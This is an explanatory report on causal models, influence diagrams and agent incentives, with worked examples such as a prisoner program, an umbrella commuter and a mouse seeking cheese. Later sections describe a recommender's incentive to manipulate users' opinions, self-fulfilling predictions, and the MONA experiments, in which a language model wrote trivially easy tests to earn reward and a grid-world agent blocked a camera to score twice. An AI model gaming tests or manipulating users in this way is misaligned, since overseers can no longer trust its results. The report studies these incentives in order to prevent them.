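Often we care about only some of the consequences. Garrabrant therefore calls X counterfactable relative to another variable W if the factors in X's history, taken together, are orthogonal to W given X. Then how X gets its new value makes no difference to W. For example, Y is counterfactable relative to what the display shows. If the display was copying and a 0 had arrived, it would have shown a 0, however the 0 came about. But Y is not counterfactable relative to the bit sent.

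This condition is demanding. In the prison graph, taking part in the program (T) is counterfactable relative to social skills, because whatever leads a prisoner to take part affects social skills only through participation. It is not counterfactable relative to rearrest, because motivation affects both. For a factored set built from a graph, if T is counterfactable relative to W, then W given T depends only on factors outside T's history, and P(w | t) equals P(w | do(t)). So relative counterfactability fails whenever these two probabilities differ, as with the rearrest rates of 20% and 40%, and those are the cases where people most need Pearl's method.

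### Overriding a mechanism

Pearl's intervention do(Y = 0) replaces the equation for Y and leaves X and V alone. A 0 can then arrive even when the line flips a 0, perhaps because someone has jammed the receiver. None of the four outcomes has these values, and the chimera function never produces an outcome outside the set. To reason about a jammed receiver, we have to include outcomes in which it is jammed.

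The model of the display already has such outcomes. Setting the display's factor to "stuck at 1" makes the displayed bit Z equal 1 and leaves X, V and Y unchanged, which is the effect of do(Z = 1).

When we build a factored set from a causal graph, every node gets factors that can play this role. Leaving social skills aside again, participation has one factor for what the prisoner does if unmotivated and another for what he does if motivated. Changing both to "takes part" makes him take part without changing his motivation. Doing this for all prisoners gives a rearrest rate of 40%, the same as Pearl's formula. A factored set built this way can reproduce every intervention on the graph's nodes, but only if we record which factors belong to which node.

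### An assumption about what would have happened

The construction also answers some counterfactual questions that the graph does not. In the factored set for A → B (participation and rearrest), B₀ is whether the prisoner would be rearrested without the program, and B₁ is whether he would be rearrested with it. B₀ and B₁ are factors, so they are independent. The graph does not require this assumption about counterfactuals.

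The following check is not taken from Garrabrant's paper or from the later one with his colleagues. Let the noise variable for B be a number from 1 to 10, each equally likely and independent of A. In all three structural causal models below, a prisoner who does not take part is rearrested if his number is 5 or less. The models differ in which numbers lead to rearrest for participants:

| Model | Numbers that lead to rearrest with the program | Program prevents rearrest | Program causes rearrest | Rearrested participants who would have been rearrested anyway |
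|---|---|---|---|---|
| Never harmful | 1 and 2 | 30% | 0% | 100% |
| Independent responses | 1 and 6 | 40% | 10% | 50% |
| No overlap | 6 and 7 | 50% | 20% | 0% |

The three models share the graph A → B. In each, the rearrest rate is 50% without the program and 20% with it, whether prisoners choose to take part or someone makes them. Forcing a value on B has no effect on A in any of the models. They therefore agree on the observed data and on every intervention. But they disagree about whether a participant who was rearrested would have avoided rearrest without the program, with answers ranging from "certainly not" to "certainly".

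The factored set built from the graph always gives the answer in the middle row. No experiment on A and B can show whether that answer is right, because nobody can both take part and not take part. Garrabrant and colleagues connect the independence of the factors to the principle of independent mechanisms, a common assumption in causal modelling. That principle supports treating the mechanisms behind different variables as independent, but it is a much weaker reason to treat two responses of the same prisoner as independent, since someone with nowhere to live may be more likely to be rearrested whether or not they take part.

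We can easily remove the extra independence by merging B₀ and B₁ into one factor with four values, one for each pair of responses. The set still has the same eight elements, but B₀ and B₁ can now depend on each other in any way. If we do this for every node, the factored set still allows the same distributions over the nodes, so orthogonality between nodes still matches d-separation. Each node also still has its own factor, so ancestors are still strictly before their descendants.

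The inference from the telegraph data also commits us to a counterfactual claim. X and V are orthogonal in every model that fits the database, so changing the factors behind X cannot change V. If the line flipped a 0, it would certainly have flipped a 1 had we sent that instead. In the factored set from the graph X → Y, the chance that it would have flipped the 1 is only 20%, because the responses to a 0 and to a 1 are separate factors. Both models predict the same result for every experiment in which we choose what to send. So inferring from equal error rates that a single process flips both kinds of bit tells us an order in time only if we accept a counterfactual that such experiments can't test.

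### Is an exact copy a different variable?

To reproduce Pearl's interventions, we had to remember which factors belonged to which node. Garrabrant doesn't think nodes have this special status. In the interview he called his position "variable non-realism" and said it was probably his biggest philosophical disagreement with Pearl's framework. On this view, a variable is only the information it carries. If X and X′ are exact copies, they are the same partition of the outcomes and have the same history, so neither can be strictly before the other. It also makes no sense to ask which of them a third variable depends on.

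Pearl's framework can distinguish a variable from an exact copy of it. Suppose X is the bit sent down a line, Y is the bit received, and X′ is an exact copy of X. X′ could be the output of a relay that passes the bit on to the line, which gives the graph X → X′ → Y, or an entry in a logbook that nobody reads, which gives X′ ← X → Y. If the copying is perfect, both cases produce the same data. But forcing the relay to output a 1 changes what arrives, while writing a 1 in the logbook does not. Anyone repairing the line needs to know which case they are in, and they can't work that out from the fact that X and X′ carry the same information.

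Garrabrant's factored sets can distinguish the relay from the logbook if we add outcomes, just as adding misread numbers separated the stories about envelopes. If someone could force the relay, then its output differs from the sent bit in some possible outcome. Including that outcome makes X and X′ different partitions, and we can then give tampering its own factor. But to write down the new outcomes, we have to know what tampering with the relay would do to the received bit, which is the knowledge that Pearl puts into the arrows.

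Garrabrant's case is stronger when one variable is a function of another by definition. In the earlier example, two judges' mean score determines a contestant's chance of winning. In the graph scores → mean → result, Pearl's intervention can set the mean to 1 while both scores stay at 0. Two zeros cannot have a mean of 1, although a scoreboard could display the wrong mean. In a factored set whose factors are the scores and the ticket, we can change the mean only by changing a score. The mean is still counterfactable relative to the result, because which judge changed their score makes no difference to who wins.

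Garrabrant also has in mind systems in which the same calculation happens in several places. Suppose two calculators run the same program. One could break, but a model that ignores breakdowns treats their outputs as the same variable. If we ask what would follow if the program gave a different answer, we usually want both outputs to change. In a graph with a node for each calculator, we would have to remember to set both. Similarly, if a graph has one node for an agent and another for a coarser description of that agent, we have to decide which node the arrows leave from, and Garrabrant doubts that this question has a good answer.

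People who work with causal graphs also discuss whether we can intervene on every variable. *Causal Discovery Grounding and the Naturalness Assumption* (2026) notes that causal discovery typically assumes we can. It considers variables that are nearly functions of others, which may have no well-defined intervention, and describes how an observed variable can stand in for an intervention on X. If the stand-in gives no further information about Y once we know X, we can treat this as a sign that how X got its value doesn't matter to Y. Relative counterfactability requires everything in X's history to meet the same condition.

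### One model for each level

*Causal abstraction* is another way to handle the judges, and it keeps Pearl's interventions. It puts the individual scores in a detailed model and the mean in a separate, coarse one, so we don't have to say what happens if we set the mean and hold the scores fixed. A function, usually written τ, maps each state of the detailed model to a state of the coarse one, and interventions on the detailed model correspond to interventions on the coarse one.

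*Abstracting Causal Models* (Beckers and Halpern, 2018) illustrates this with an election. The 99 voters are in three groups of 33, and a campaign can run one, both or neither of two advertisements. Voters in the same group respond to the advertisements with the same probabilities. The detailed model has a variable for each vote and one for the total number of votes in favour. The coarse model replaces the individual votes with a total for each group, and the overall total with the winning side.

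We can now predict the first advertisement's effect in two ways. We can work out the 99 votes in the detailed model and add them up, or run the advertisement in the coarse model and read off the group totals and the winner. If both methods give the same probabilities for every intervention we allow, the coarse model is an *exact transformation* of the detailed one, a notion that Rubenstein and colleagues proposed in 2017.

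The result depends heavily on which interventions we allow. In the election example, we allow only interventions on the advertisements. Forcing voter 3 to vote in favour would have no clear counterpart in the coarse model, because fixing one vote does not fix the group's total. *Approximate Causal Abstraction* (2019) describes such cases as partial interventions on a coarse variable.

Allowing too few interventions causes the opposite problem. If we allow none, only the observed probabilities have to match. Both A → B and B → A can then be exact transformations of the same detailed model, since either graph can fit any joint distribution of two variables. *Neural Causal Abstractions* (2024) has an example of a coarse model that still passes the test after losing one of its causal relationships.

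Beckers and Halpern think that exact transformations hide important differences, and they give a series of stricter definitions:

- A *uniform transformation* has to work whatever the distribution of the noise, so a convenient choice of probabilities cannot make two different models match.
- In an *abstraction*, τ also determines which interventions correspond to each other, so nobody can choose that correspondence separately to make the models fit.
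- A *strong abstraction* takes into account all potential interventions on the coarse model, instead of a list chosen in advance.
- A *constructive abstraction* is a strong abstraction that sorts the detailed variables into groups and turns each group into a single coarse variable, as with the voters.

They expect the constructive kind to be the most useful in practice. They also warn against replacing several variables with their sum if different settings with the same sum lead to different outcomes. This resembles relative counterfactability, but a variable can meet one condition and not the other. Suppose we set the first group's total to 20. Which 20 people voted in favour doesn't affect the winner, so the total is a good coarse variable. But the total isn't counterfactable relative to the winner, because its history includes the advertisements, which also influence the other two groups.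 We can still set it in the coarse model, because Pearl's intervention holds the advertisements fixed.

Causal abstraction has no agreed definition. *Abstraction between Structural Causal Models* (Zennaro, 2022) reviews proposals that all require interventions to match across levels, at least approximately, but differ on what else τ should preserve. Some let the coarse model ignore some of the detailed variables, and others require it to account for all of them. One requires the coarse model to respect the direction of every arrow, while another places no constraint on arrows, so the coarse model can drop or even reverse them. If reversals are allowed, two models can count as descriptions of the same system at different levels even when they have opposite directions of causation.

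With causal abstraction, we can't reason about both levels in one model. For example, we can't ask whether a judge's score is independent of the result given the mean, because the score and the mean are in different models. We also have to choose the variables at each level in advance, which Garrabrant wanted to avoid. A factored set includes both levels, but we can't simply set a coarse variable and leave its causes alone. We need to know which factors to change, and the set must already contain outcomes in which the usual mechanism fails.

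## How does an influence diagram show what an agent has an incentive to do?

An influence diagram is a causal graph in which some nodes stand for an agent's decisions and others for what the agent is trying to maximize. We can use it to check for incentives by looking for paths. Whatever the probabilities are, an agent can gain by influencing something only if arrows lead from its decision to that thing, and on from there to its utility. Other incentives depend on what the agent can usefully learn, and to check for those we also need d-separation.

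*Understanding Agent Incentives using Causal Influence Diagrams* (Everitt, Ortega and colleagues, 2019) traces influence diagrams to Ronald Howard and James Matheson, who described them in 1984. Decision analysts used the diagrams to help people make good decisions, and most later work on their graphical rules aimed to find the best policy faster. Everitt and colleagues instead took a machine learning system's objective as given and asked what behaviour it encourages. The paper defined two kinds of incentive, which Everitt and colleagues renamed in *Agent Incentives* (2021), where they also added two more.

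### Decisions, utilities and policies

A causal influence diagram is a DAG with three kinds of node:

- A decision node is something the agent chooses.
- A utility node is a number that the agent wants to be high. It has no children, and if there are several, the agent maximizes their expected sum.
- A chance node is anything else. (The 2021 paper calls these structure nodes.)

An arrow from a variable into a decision is an information link, meaning the agent knows the variable's value when it chooses. All other arrows stand for causal influence, as in Pearl's graphs.

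A policy is a rule that gives a decision for each combination of observed values, possibly with some randomness. A *structural causal influence model* is a structural causal model in which the decision nodes have no function until the agent picks a policy. The policy supplies that function, so Pearl's interventions and counterfactuals work as before. The 2019 paper used conditional probabilities instead of functions, but conditional probabilities are not enough for the two concepts added in 2021, which involve counterfactuals.

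Most of the theory also requires the arrows to be causal, which decision analysts did not always require. The earlier example of the relay and the logbook, which no data could tell apart, shows why this matters. If an agent chooses the transmitted bit and gains utility when a 1 arrives, it has a reason to care what the relay contains, because the relay is on the path from its decision to its utility. It has no reason to care about the logbook. Everitt and colleagues make the same point with an abstract pair of diagrams.

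### Should she carry an umbrella?

Suppose it rains on 30% of days, and a commuter has to decide whether to carry an umbrella. Her utility is 10, minus 2 if she carries the umbrella, and minus 10 if she gets wet:

| | Dry day | Rainy day |
|---|---|---|
| Carries umbrella | 8 | 8 |
| Leaves it at home | 10 | 0 |

The diagram is rain → utility ← umbrella, with no information links, so she has to do the same thing whatever the weather. Carrying the umbrella gives her 8, and leaving it gives her 0.7 × 10 = 7, so she always carries it.

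If she can see whether it is raining before she leaves, we add an information link from rain to umbrella. She now carries the umbrella only when it rains, and her expected utility is 0.7 × 10 + 0.3 × 8 = 9.4. The value of information for rain is the increase in her expected utility, 9.4 − 8 = 1.4. Decision analysts also call this the *value of clairvoyance* (*Efficient Value of Information Computation*, 2013).

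Now suppose she sees only a forecast, which is right 80% of the time whether or not it rains. She does better to leave the umbrella at home if the chance of rain is below 20%. After a dry forecast, the chance of rain is 0.06 / 0.62, or about 10%, so she leaves it. After a rainy forecast, the chance is 0.24 / 0.38, or about 63%, so she takes it. Her expected utility is 0.56 × 10 + 0.06 × 0 + 0.38 × 8 = 8.64. The forecast therefore adds 0.64 to her expected utility, and seeing the rain itself would add another 0.76.

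A less accurate forecast can have no value to her. If it is right only 60% of the time, the chance of rain after a dry forecast is 0.12 / 0.54, or about 22%. She carries the umbrella whatever the forecast is, even though it is still evidence about the weather.

### Four kinds of incentive

Adding a node for whether she gets wet helps illustrate the four concepts of the 2021 paper. The diagram now has the arrows rain → forecast → umbrella, rain → wet ← umbrella, and wet → utility ← umbrella. The forecast is right 80% of the time, so the best policy is to follow it.

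A variable X has **value of information** if the agent can achieve higher utility when it observes X than when it does not. X cannot be a descendant of the decision, because an information link from X to the decision would then create a cycle.

X has a **response incentive** if every optimal policy responds to X, meaning that some intervention on X would change the decision in some circumstances. The agent need not observe X. For example, the commuter responds to rain because rain affects the forecast.

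X has **value of control** if the agent could do better by choosing the function for X as well as its policy. If the commuter could stop the rain, she would leave the umbrella at home and get 10 instead of 8.64. If she could choose how the forecast depends on the weather, she would make it perfect and get 9.4, but fixing the forecast at one value would gain her nothing. Everitt and colleagues therefore distinguished in 2019 between wanting direct control and wanting better information.

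**Instrumental control incentive.** Value of control covers things the agent has no power over, such as the weather. The fourth concept is about what it can influence with its decision. Write X_d for the value that X would have if the decision were d, and U_{X_d} for the total utility if X had that value and the agent still acted on its policy. There is an instrumental control incentive on X if, for some set of observations and some alternative decision d, every optimal policy satisfies

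E[U_{X_d} | observations] ≠ E[U | observations]

After a rainy forecast, the commuter carries the umbrella and gets a utility of 8. If she carried it but got as wet as she would have without it, she would expect only 8 − 10 × 0.63, or about 1.7. Her decision therefore gains utility partly by keeping her dry. Instrumental control incentives don't include side effects. If the umbrella also drips on the hall floor and she doesn't mind, she has no instrumental control incentive on the state of the floor, although her decision affects it.

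In the umbrella example, the incentives are:

| | Value of information | Response incentive | Value of control | Instrumental control incentive |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rain | 0.76 | Yes | 1.36 | No |
| Forecast | 0.64 | Yes | 0.76 | No |
| Getting wet | Not defined | No | 1.36 | Yes |

### The graphical criteria

We needed the probabilities and utilities to compute that table, but Everitt and colleagues also give a test for each concept that uses only the diagram. The first three tests depend on which observations could be useful, and we use d-separation to identify those observations.

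An observation is *nonrequisite* if the decision and the other observations together d-separate it from every utility node downstream of the decision. Suppose the commuter also hears a neighbour repeat the forecast, sometimes wrongly. Once she knows the forecast, the neighbour can't tell her anything more about whether she will get wet, so the neighbour's report is nonrequisite. We get the reduced diagram by deleting the information links from all nonrequisite observations.

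| Concept | A diagram permits it for X if and only if |
|---|---|
| Value of information | X would be a requisite observation if we added an information link from X to the decision |
| Response incentive | The reduced diagram has a directed path from X to the decision |
| Value of control | The reduced diagram has a directed path from X to a utility node |
| Instrumental control incentive | The diagram has a directed path from the decision to a utility node that passes through X |

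Each criterion is sound and complete. Soundness means that if the criterion rules out an incentive, no model with that diagram has that incentive, whatever the model's functions and probabilities. Completeness means that if the criterion doesn't rule it out, at least one model with that diagram has it. A diagram alone can therefore prove that an incentive is absent, but can only show that one is possible.

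The proof for instrumental control incentives is the simplest. If no directed path runs from the decision to X, X_d is the same for every d. If none runs from X to a utility node, changing X doesn't change the utility. In both cases the two expectations are equal. Conversely, if a directed path runs from the decision through X to a utility node, we can let each node on the path copy the one before it. The decision then affects the utility only through X, so there is an incentive to control X.

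For value of information, soundness follows from d-separation, and other researchers had already proved it. Completeness is harder because d-separation only concerns dependence. Two variables may be dependent without that changing the best decision, as with the 60% forecast. Proving completeness requires constructing a model in which the information changes what the agent should do.

A cipher illustrates the construction. Suppose an agent sees an encrypted bit, which is the XOR of a message and a random key, and gets utility 1 if it guesses the message correctly. The diagram contains the path key → encrypted bit ← message → utility. The key alone gives no information about the message, but the agent has observed the encrypted bit, which is a collider, so the path is open. Learning the key would raise the agent's expected utility from 0.5 to 1, because it could then decode the message. The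 general proof chains such steps together, so that the agent has to combine all the observations along a path to find out what to do.

Deleting several links at once also needs some care. If two observations are exact copies, each is useless to someone who has the other, but deleting both would lose the information. d-separation never marks both copies as nonrequisite, because it obeys the intersection rule, and the 2021 proof relies on this rule. (It can also fail to mark either copy, since it ignores determinism.)

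### How often does a permitted incentive exist?

Everitt and colleagues acknowledged in 2019 that their criteria can overestimate incentives, but suggested that this might rarely matter. Meek had proved that almost all distributions are faithful to their graph, and they thought his theorem could probably be adapted to show that almost all distributions produce the incentives their diagram permits.

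The umbrella example shows that no such theorem can hold for value of information. With these utilities and this chance of rain, the forecast is worthless at any accuracy between 50% and about 63%, and small changes to the other numbers don't affect this. The models in which the forecast has no value therefore have positive measure, unlike Meek's unfaithful distributions. They are also faithful, since the forecast still depends on the rain. Any difference in the probabilities creates a dependence, but information has value only if it changes which decision is best. No such theorem can hold for response incentives either, because a commuter who always carries her umbrella doesn't respond to the weather.

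### Two tests of fairness

In the first main example of the 2021 paper, a university trains a model to predict applicants' grades. The model's inputs are each applicant's gender and high school, and its utility is the accuracy of the prediction. Race affects which high school an applicant attended, the school affects the quality of their education, and education affects their grade. By assumption, gender has no effect on any of these.

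Gender is d-separated from accuracy given the high school and the prediction, so it is nonrequisite and has no response incentive. The high school is requisite, so the reduced diagram contains the path race → high school → prediction. The diagram therefore permits a response incentive on race, even though race is not an input to the model.

Response incentives matter for *counterfactual fairness*, which requires that changing a person's race or gender would not change the decision about them. Everitt and colleagues prove that every optimal policy violates this condition if and only if the sensitive attribute has a response incentive. They suggest withholding the high school from the model, so that race has no path to the prediction. Race would then have value of information, because nothing the model observes makes it redundant, so the university would have to make sure that race doesn't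 affect the prediction through some other variable.

The 2019 paper used a different test, which an agent fails if it would gain by learning the sensitive attribute. Its example came from Berkeley, which admitted a smaller share of women than of men because women applied to more competitive departments. Everitt and colleagues compared two hypothetical universities that both take an applicant's choice of department into account. One wants the right number of students in each department, and the other uses the department as a covert way to reduce the number of women. The causal path from gender to admission is the same for both, but only the second university fails the test, because only it would gain by learning an applicant's gender.

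The two tests give different results for the first university. Gender affects the choice of department, and department is a requisite observation, so the diagram permits a response incentive on gender. By the 2021 paper's standard, this university has a potential incentive to be unfair. The grade predictor passes the 2019 test for race, because race adds nothing when the model already has the high school as an input. The diagrams show exactly where the two ideas of fairness differ, but they can't determine which one a university should adopt.

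### Clicks and opinions

The other main example in the 2021 paper is the recommender system from the start of this report. It chooses posts using a model of the user's original opinions, and its utility is the number of clicks. The diagram contains the path posts → influenced opinions → clicks, so it permits an instrumental control incentive on the user's opinions. For example, an emotional user's clicks may be easier to predict, so the system may get more clicks by showing posts that provoke strong emotions.

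The user's original opinions have value of control, since the system could get more clicks from a user who had started out with other views. But the system has no instrumental control incentive on them, because it can't change the past.

Everitt and colleagues propose rewarding the system for the clicks a separate model predicts the original user would have made, instead of for actual clicks. The influenced opinions then have no path to the utility, so the system gains nothing by changing them. But this works only if the predictions are about the original user. A click model trained on people who have already scrolled through the system's posts would include the effects of those posts, which would restore the path. Everitt and colleagues suggest training the model on posts offered one at a time.

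A similar problem arises with a question-answering system that is rewarded for correct answers. If people act on its answers, the path answer → world → reward gives it a potential incentive to make self-fulfilling predictions. For instance, it could predict that a company will go bankrupt, causing investors to abandon the company. Everitt and colleagues analyse a remedy by Stuart Armstrong in which a coin toss decides what happens to each answer. On heads, people read the answer but the reward is always 0, which removes the arrow from world to reward. On tails, the system is rewarded if the answer turns out to be right, but nobody reads it, which removes the arrow from answer to world.

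### What the diagrams leave out

This remedy also illustrates that influence diagrams are bad at showing causal relationships that change, a limit stated in both papers. It had to be drawn as two diagrams, one for heads and one for tails. A single diagram that included the coin would need an arrow from the answer to the world and another from the world to the reward, because each effect occurs in some cases. The criterion would then permit an incentive to influence the world, although no such incentive exists under Armstrong's scheme.

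Another limit is that somebody has to know the graph. Everitt and colleagues say that this is less of a problem than usual, because many of the relationships follow from how the designers built the system. That is true of what the recommender observes and what it earns reward for. But the worry about manipulation depends on whether posts change opinions, which is a fact about people. *A Causal Markov Condition for Value* (2026) gives an algorithm that constructs an influence diagram automatically from a causal graph. It adds a utility node for each variable that contributes some value of its own, with arrows into it from that variable and its causal children. The algorithm doesn't help with finding the causal graph.

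The criteria also do not measure how strong an incentive is. In the umbrella example, the same diagram fits both a forecast worth 0.64 and one worth nothing. For a real recommender, we would want to know whether manipulating users gains it a thousandth of a click or doubles its reward. *Incentive-Responsive Agents* (2026) calls Everitt and colleagues' approach descriptive. It proposes instead to install an incentive in a running agent and measure whether the agent's behaviour changes.

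Finally, the theory assumes that agents choose optimally and have correct beliefs. Everitt and colleagues defend the first assumption by arguing that systems get closer to optimal choice as they become more intelligent. The second assumption matters because an agent that wrongly believes it can influence something may try to do so, even if the true diagram has no path from its decision to that thing. Everitt and colleagues mention that other researchers have extended influence diagrams to represent an agent's beliefs.

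### Several decisions

The four criteria apply to a single decision, but many AI systems make several decisions in sequence. *A Complete Criterion for Value of Information in Soluble Influence Diagrams* (van Merwijk, Carey and Everitt, 2022) proved the first complete criterion for value of information with several decisions. Applying it means deleting nonrequisite links one at a time and checking the remaining links again after each deletion. An observation can have value of information if and only if its link remains at the end.

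The repetition is necessary because deleting one link can make another useless. Suppose the commuter sees the forecast in the evening and decides whether to leave herself a note. In the morning she sees both the note and the forecast, and decides whether to take the umbrella. The note adds nothing to the forecast, so we delete the link from the note to the morning decision. Before this deletion, the link from the forecast to the evening decision looks useful, because the note could influence the morning decision. Afterwards the note has no effect on utility, so seeing the forecast in the evening is useless and we can delete that link too.

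The result covers only *soluble* diagrams, meaning those where the agent can work out the best rule for each decision without knowing what rules it followed for earlier ones. An agent that remembers its past decisions and observations can always do this. But suppose that in the morning the commuter sees only the note and has forgotten the forecast. She could have chosen to leave a note for rain or for dry weather, so the best way to read it depends on the rule she used when she wrote it. To test for solubility, van Merwijk and his co-authors add a node for each decision's rule, much like the mechanism nodes in the next section, and check for d-separation.

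The theorem also doesn't apply to remembering an earlier decision. Suppose an agent makes two choices that both affect its utility. By the graphical test, the second choice may benefit from information about the first. But the agent can decide in advance what the first choice will be, so it doesn't need to observe it.

*Toward a Complete Criterion for Value of Information in Insoluble Decision Problems* (Carey, Lee and Evans, 2024) analyses a proposed criterion for diagrams that are not soluble. It proves that some of the criterion's conditions are necessary for ruling out value of information, but leaves open whether the others are.

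Researchers have also extended the diagrams to several agents. *The Design and Composition of Structural Causal Decision Processes* (2026) credits Daphne Koller and Brian Milch with the first multi-agent version. It reports that researchers have used later structural versions to model agents that tamper with their own reward, and to define honesty, deception and manipulation. With several agents, the modeller must also determine which decisions belong to the same agent. *Causal Foundations of Collective Agency* (Jørgensen, Weichwald and Hammond, 2026) studies when a group of simpler agents counts as a single agent with goals of its own.

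### Trained agents

Most of these results are theorems about ideal agents. *MONA* (Farquhar, Varma and colleagues, 2025) uses the criterion for instrumental control incentives to analyse a training method, then tests the method on trained agents. The paper addresses *multi-step reward hacking*, in which an agent takes an early action that lets it get undeserved reward later.

In ordinary reinforcement learning, an agent's objective includes all its future rewards. Its diagram has paths from each action through later states to later rewards, so the agent can have an incentive to control all of those states and rewards. MONA, short for Myopic Optimization with Non-myopic Approval, trains each action only on its immediate reward and on an overseer's judgement of how useful the action will be. Later rewards are not part of the objective for that action, so the agent has no incentive to control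 later states. The MONA paper describes the recommender with predicted clicks as a special case of its method.

In one experiment, a language model (Gemini 1.5 Flash) wrote tests for a programming problem and then wrote code to pass them. It earned reward for valid, correct tests, even if they didn't cover the whole problem, and then for code that passed them. With ordinary training, the model learned to write very simple tests that were easy to pass. Its measured reward was high, but its code did badly on separate, high-quality tests. With MONA and the same rewards, its measured reward was lower, but its code did better on the separate tests. The experiment used ten random seeds for each kind of training.

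In another experiment, agents in a simple grid world had to push a box into a hole. A camera ended the episode when it detected a box going in. An agent that planned far enough ahead learned to block the camera with a box so that it could score twice, while the MONA agent did not.

Both results agree with the diagrams' predictions, but the language model result is better evidence that the predictions are useful in practice. The grid-world agent came from an algorithm that computes the optimal policy, so the theorem applies to it almost directly. The trained language model was not guaranteed to be optimal, but it still behaved as the incentive analysis suggested. However, the authors had told the model at the start to act as a bad programmer so that it had room to improve, and they think this affected what it learned.

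Under MONA, the agent can still have an incentive to mislead the overseer about how useful an action is, because there is a path from the action to the overseer's approval. The method also doesn't prevent cheating in a single step, such as writing code that recognises each test and returns the expected output. The theorem covers only what training rewards, and Farquhar and colleagues point out that a model could still carry out a multi-step hack for other reasons, such as the character its developers gave it.

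## How can experiments show which parts of a system are agents?

An experimenter can test whether part of a system is an agent by changing the effects of its actions and checking whether it then acts differently. Everitt and colleagues' incentive criteria need a diagram with the decisions and utilities already marked. *Discovering Agents* (Kenton, Kumar and colleagues, 2022) tries to use experiments to identify those decisions and utilities. It defines an agent as a system that would adapt its policy if its actions affected the world differently.

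For example, a firm that sets its price to maximize profit would change it if it learned that customers had become more price-sensitive. A rock that happens to be the right size to block a pipe would not change size if the pipe were wider. The firm is therefore an agent and the rock is not, even if both are perfectly suited to their situations.

Laurent Orseau and colleagues had earlier defined an agent as a system whose behaviour is shorter to describe if we assume it has an objective. Kenton and colleagues object that this definition considers only what the system actually does, so it may count the rock as an agent. It also fails for a system that makes a single yes-or-no choice, because the description of such simple behaviour can't get much shorter.

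### Rules as variables

An ordinary causal graph has a node for the price but none for the firm's pricing rule, so it can't show the rule changing. A mechanism node is an extra parent of an ordinary variable that represents the rule for setting the variable's value from its other parents. The mechanism of a decision is the agent's policy. A *mechanised graph* has a mechanism node for every ordinary variable, and arrows between mechanism nodes show which rules respond to which.

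These graphs come from the theory of causal games, which Hammond, Fox and colleagues (2023) set out in *Reasoning about Causality in Games*. A causal game is a causal influence diagram with several agents, each with its own decisions and utilities. In their main example, a worker who is either hard-working or lazy decides whether to go to university. A firm then decides whether to offer the worker a job, knowing only whether the worker went to university. The worker gains 5 from getting the job. A hard worker loses 1 by going to university, and a lazy one loses 2. The firm gains 3 by hiring a hard worker, loses 2 by hiring a lazy one, and loses 1 by rejecting a hard worker.

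Suppose nobody goes to university, and a share p of workers are hard-working. Hiring everyone gives the firm 3p − 2(1 − p) = 5p − 2 per worker on average, and rejecting everyone gives it −p, so it should hire if p is above one third. The mechanised graph therefore has an arrow from the mechanism for temperament, which is p, to the firm's policy.

The two policies also affect each other. Both kinds of worker gain by going to university if the firm hires only graduates, but not if it hires everyone. The firm can learn about a worker from a degree only if hard-working and lazy workers make different choices. The arrows between the two policies form a cycle, which Hammond and colleagues allow among mechanism nodes but not among ordinary variables. A solution of the cycle is an equilibrium, in which neither side can do better by changing only its own policy.

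Mechanism nodes can also represent whether agents know about an intervention. Suppose a government sends everyone to university. If the firm knows this before it chooses its policy, it will ignore degrees and hire if p is above one third. If it doesn't know, it will keep using its old rule. Hammond and colleagues call the first case a *pre-policy* intervention, which changes a mechanism node, and the second a *post-policy* intervention, which changes only the ordinary variable. *Characterising Interventions in Causal Games* (2024) extends the theory to interventions that some agents know about and others don't.

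The principle of independent mechanisms is that changing one mechanism does not change the others. This is reasonable for physical laws. For example, temperature depends on altitude in the same way in high countries and low ones. Kenton and colleagues point out that the principle fails when a system contains agents, because an agent's policy responds to changes in other mechanisms, and they use this failure to identify the agents.

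### A mouse on ice

The main example is a mouse in the middle of a row of three squares, which chooses to go left or right. The floor is icy, so the mouse ends up on the side it chose with probability p = 0.75 and on the opposite side otherwise. The cheese is on the right with probability q = 0.9 and on the left otherwise. The ordinary variables are the mouse's choice, its position and whether it gets the cheese. Their mechanisms are, respectively, the mouse's policy, the ice (p) and the placement of the cheese (q).

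Suppose an experimenter has these six nodes but no arrows or marks. Algorithm 1 finds the arrows by testing each pair of nodes. It holds all the other nodes fixed, varies one of the pair, and draws an arrow if the other responds. Forcing the mouse's choice changes its position, and forcing its position changes whether it gets the cheese. If the position is held fixed, forcing the choice doesn't change whether the mouse gets the cheese, so there is no direct arrow from the choice to the cheese.

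We then intervene on the mechanisms, keeping each change in place until the mouse has learned about it. If the mouse chooses right, it gets the cheese with probability pq + (1 − p)(1 − q), which is initially 0.675 + 0.025 = 0.70. The probabilities after each intervention are:

| Intervention | Cheese if it chooses right | Cheese if it chooses left | Mouse's choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (p = 0.75, q = 0.9) | 70% | 30% | Right |
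| Change the ice to p = 0.25 | 30% | 70% | Left |
| Change the placement to q = 0.1 | 30% | 70% | Left |
| Give it cheese half the time wherever it ends up, then change the ice | 50% | 50% | Does not change |
| Make it slide to a random side whatever it chooses, then change the placement | 50% | 50% | Does not change |

The second and third rows show the arrows ice → policy and placement → policy. No arrows run the other way, because forcing a different policy on the mouse changes neither the ice nor where we put the cheese.

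The last two rows show why the mouse adapts. Kenton and colleagues call an arrow from the mechanism of W to the mechanism of V *terminal* if it meets two conditions:

- V's mechanism still responds to W's mechanism after we stop W from affecting its children. This suggests that W matters for its own sake.
- V's mechanism stops responding if we stop V from affecting its own children. This suggests that V adapts because of its effects.

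The arrow from ice to policy is not terminal, because the mouse ignores the ice once its position has no effect on the cheese. The arrow from placement to policy is terminal. Getting the cheese has no children in the graph, so the first condition holds, and the last row of the table shows that the second does too.

Algorithm 2 uses the terminal arrows to classify the variables in the diagram. A variable is a decision if a terminal arrow leads into its mechanism, a utility if one leads out, and a chance node otherwise. The mouse's choice is therefore a decision, the cheese is a utility, and the position is a chance node. If there are several agents, the algorithm assigns decisions and utilities to the same agent when terminal arrows connect their mechanisms.

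The mouse gets the cheese after it makes its choice, but the arrow runs from the cheese's mechanism to the choice's mechanism. Kenton and colleagues compare this with Garrabrant's idea that agents are a way for the future to influence the past. The mouse has learned about the cheese from earlier trials, so nothing travels back in time.

### From the diagram back to the mechanisms

Algorithm 3 works in the opposite direction and needs no experiments. It takes a diagram with marked decisions and utilities and determines which mechanisms each policy should respond to. For a decision D and another variable V, it adds an extra parent to V, then checks whether D and the agent's observations d-separate this parent from all of the agent's utilities downstream of D. If they do, the agent gains nothing from knowing V's mechanism. Otherwise, the algorithm draws an arrow from that mechanism to the agent's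 policy. The arrow is terminal if V is one of the agent's utilities and a directed path runs from D to V without passing through another of those utilities.

Suppose the commuter with the umbrella can see whether it is raining. Her best rule is then to take the umbrella when it rains, whatever the chance of rain. Her observation blocks the path from the extra parent, so there is no arrow from the mechanism for rain to her policy. If she can't see the weather before she leaves, the path is open, and her policy depends on the chance of rain.

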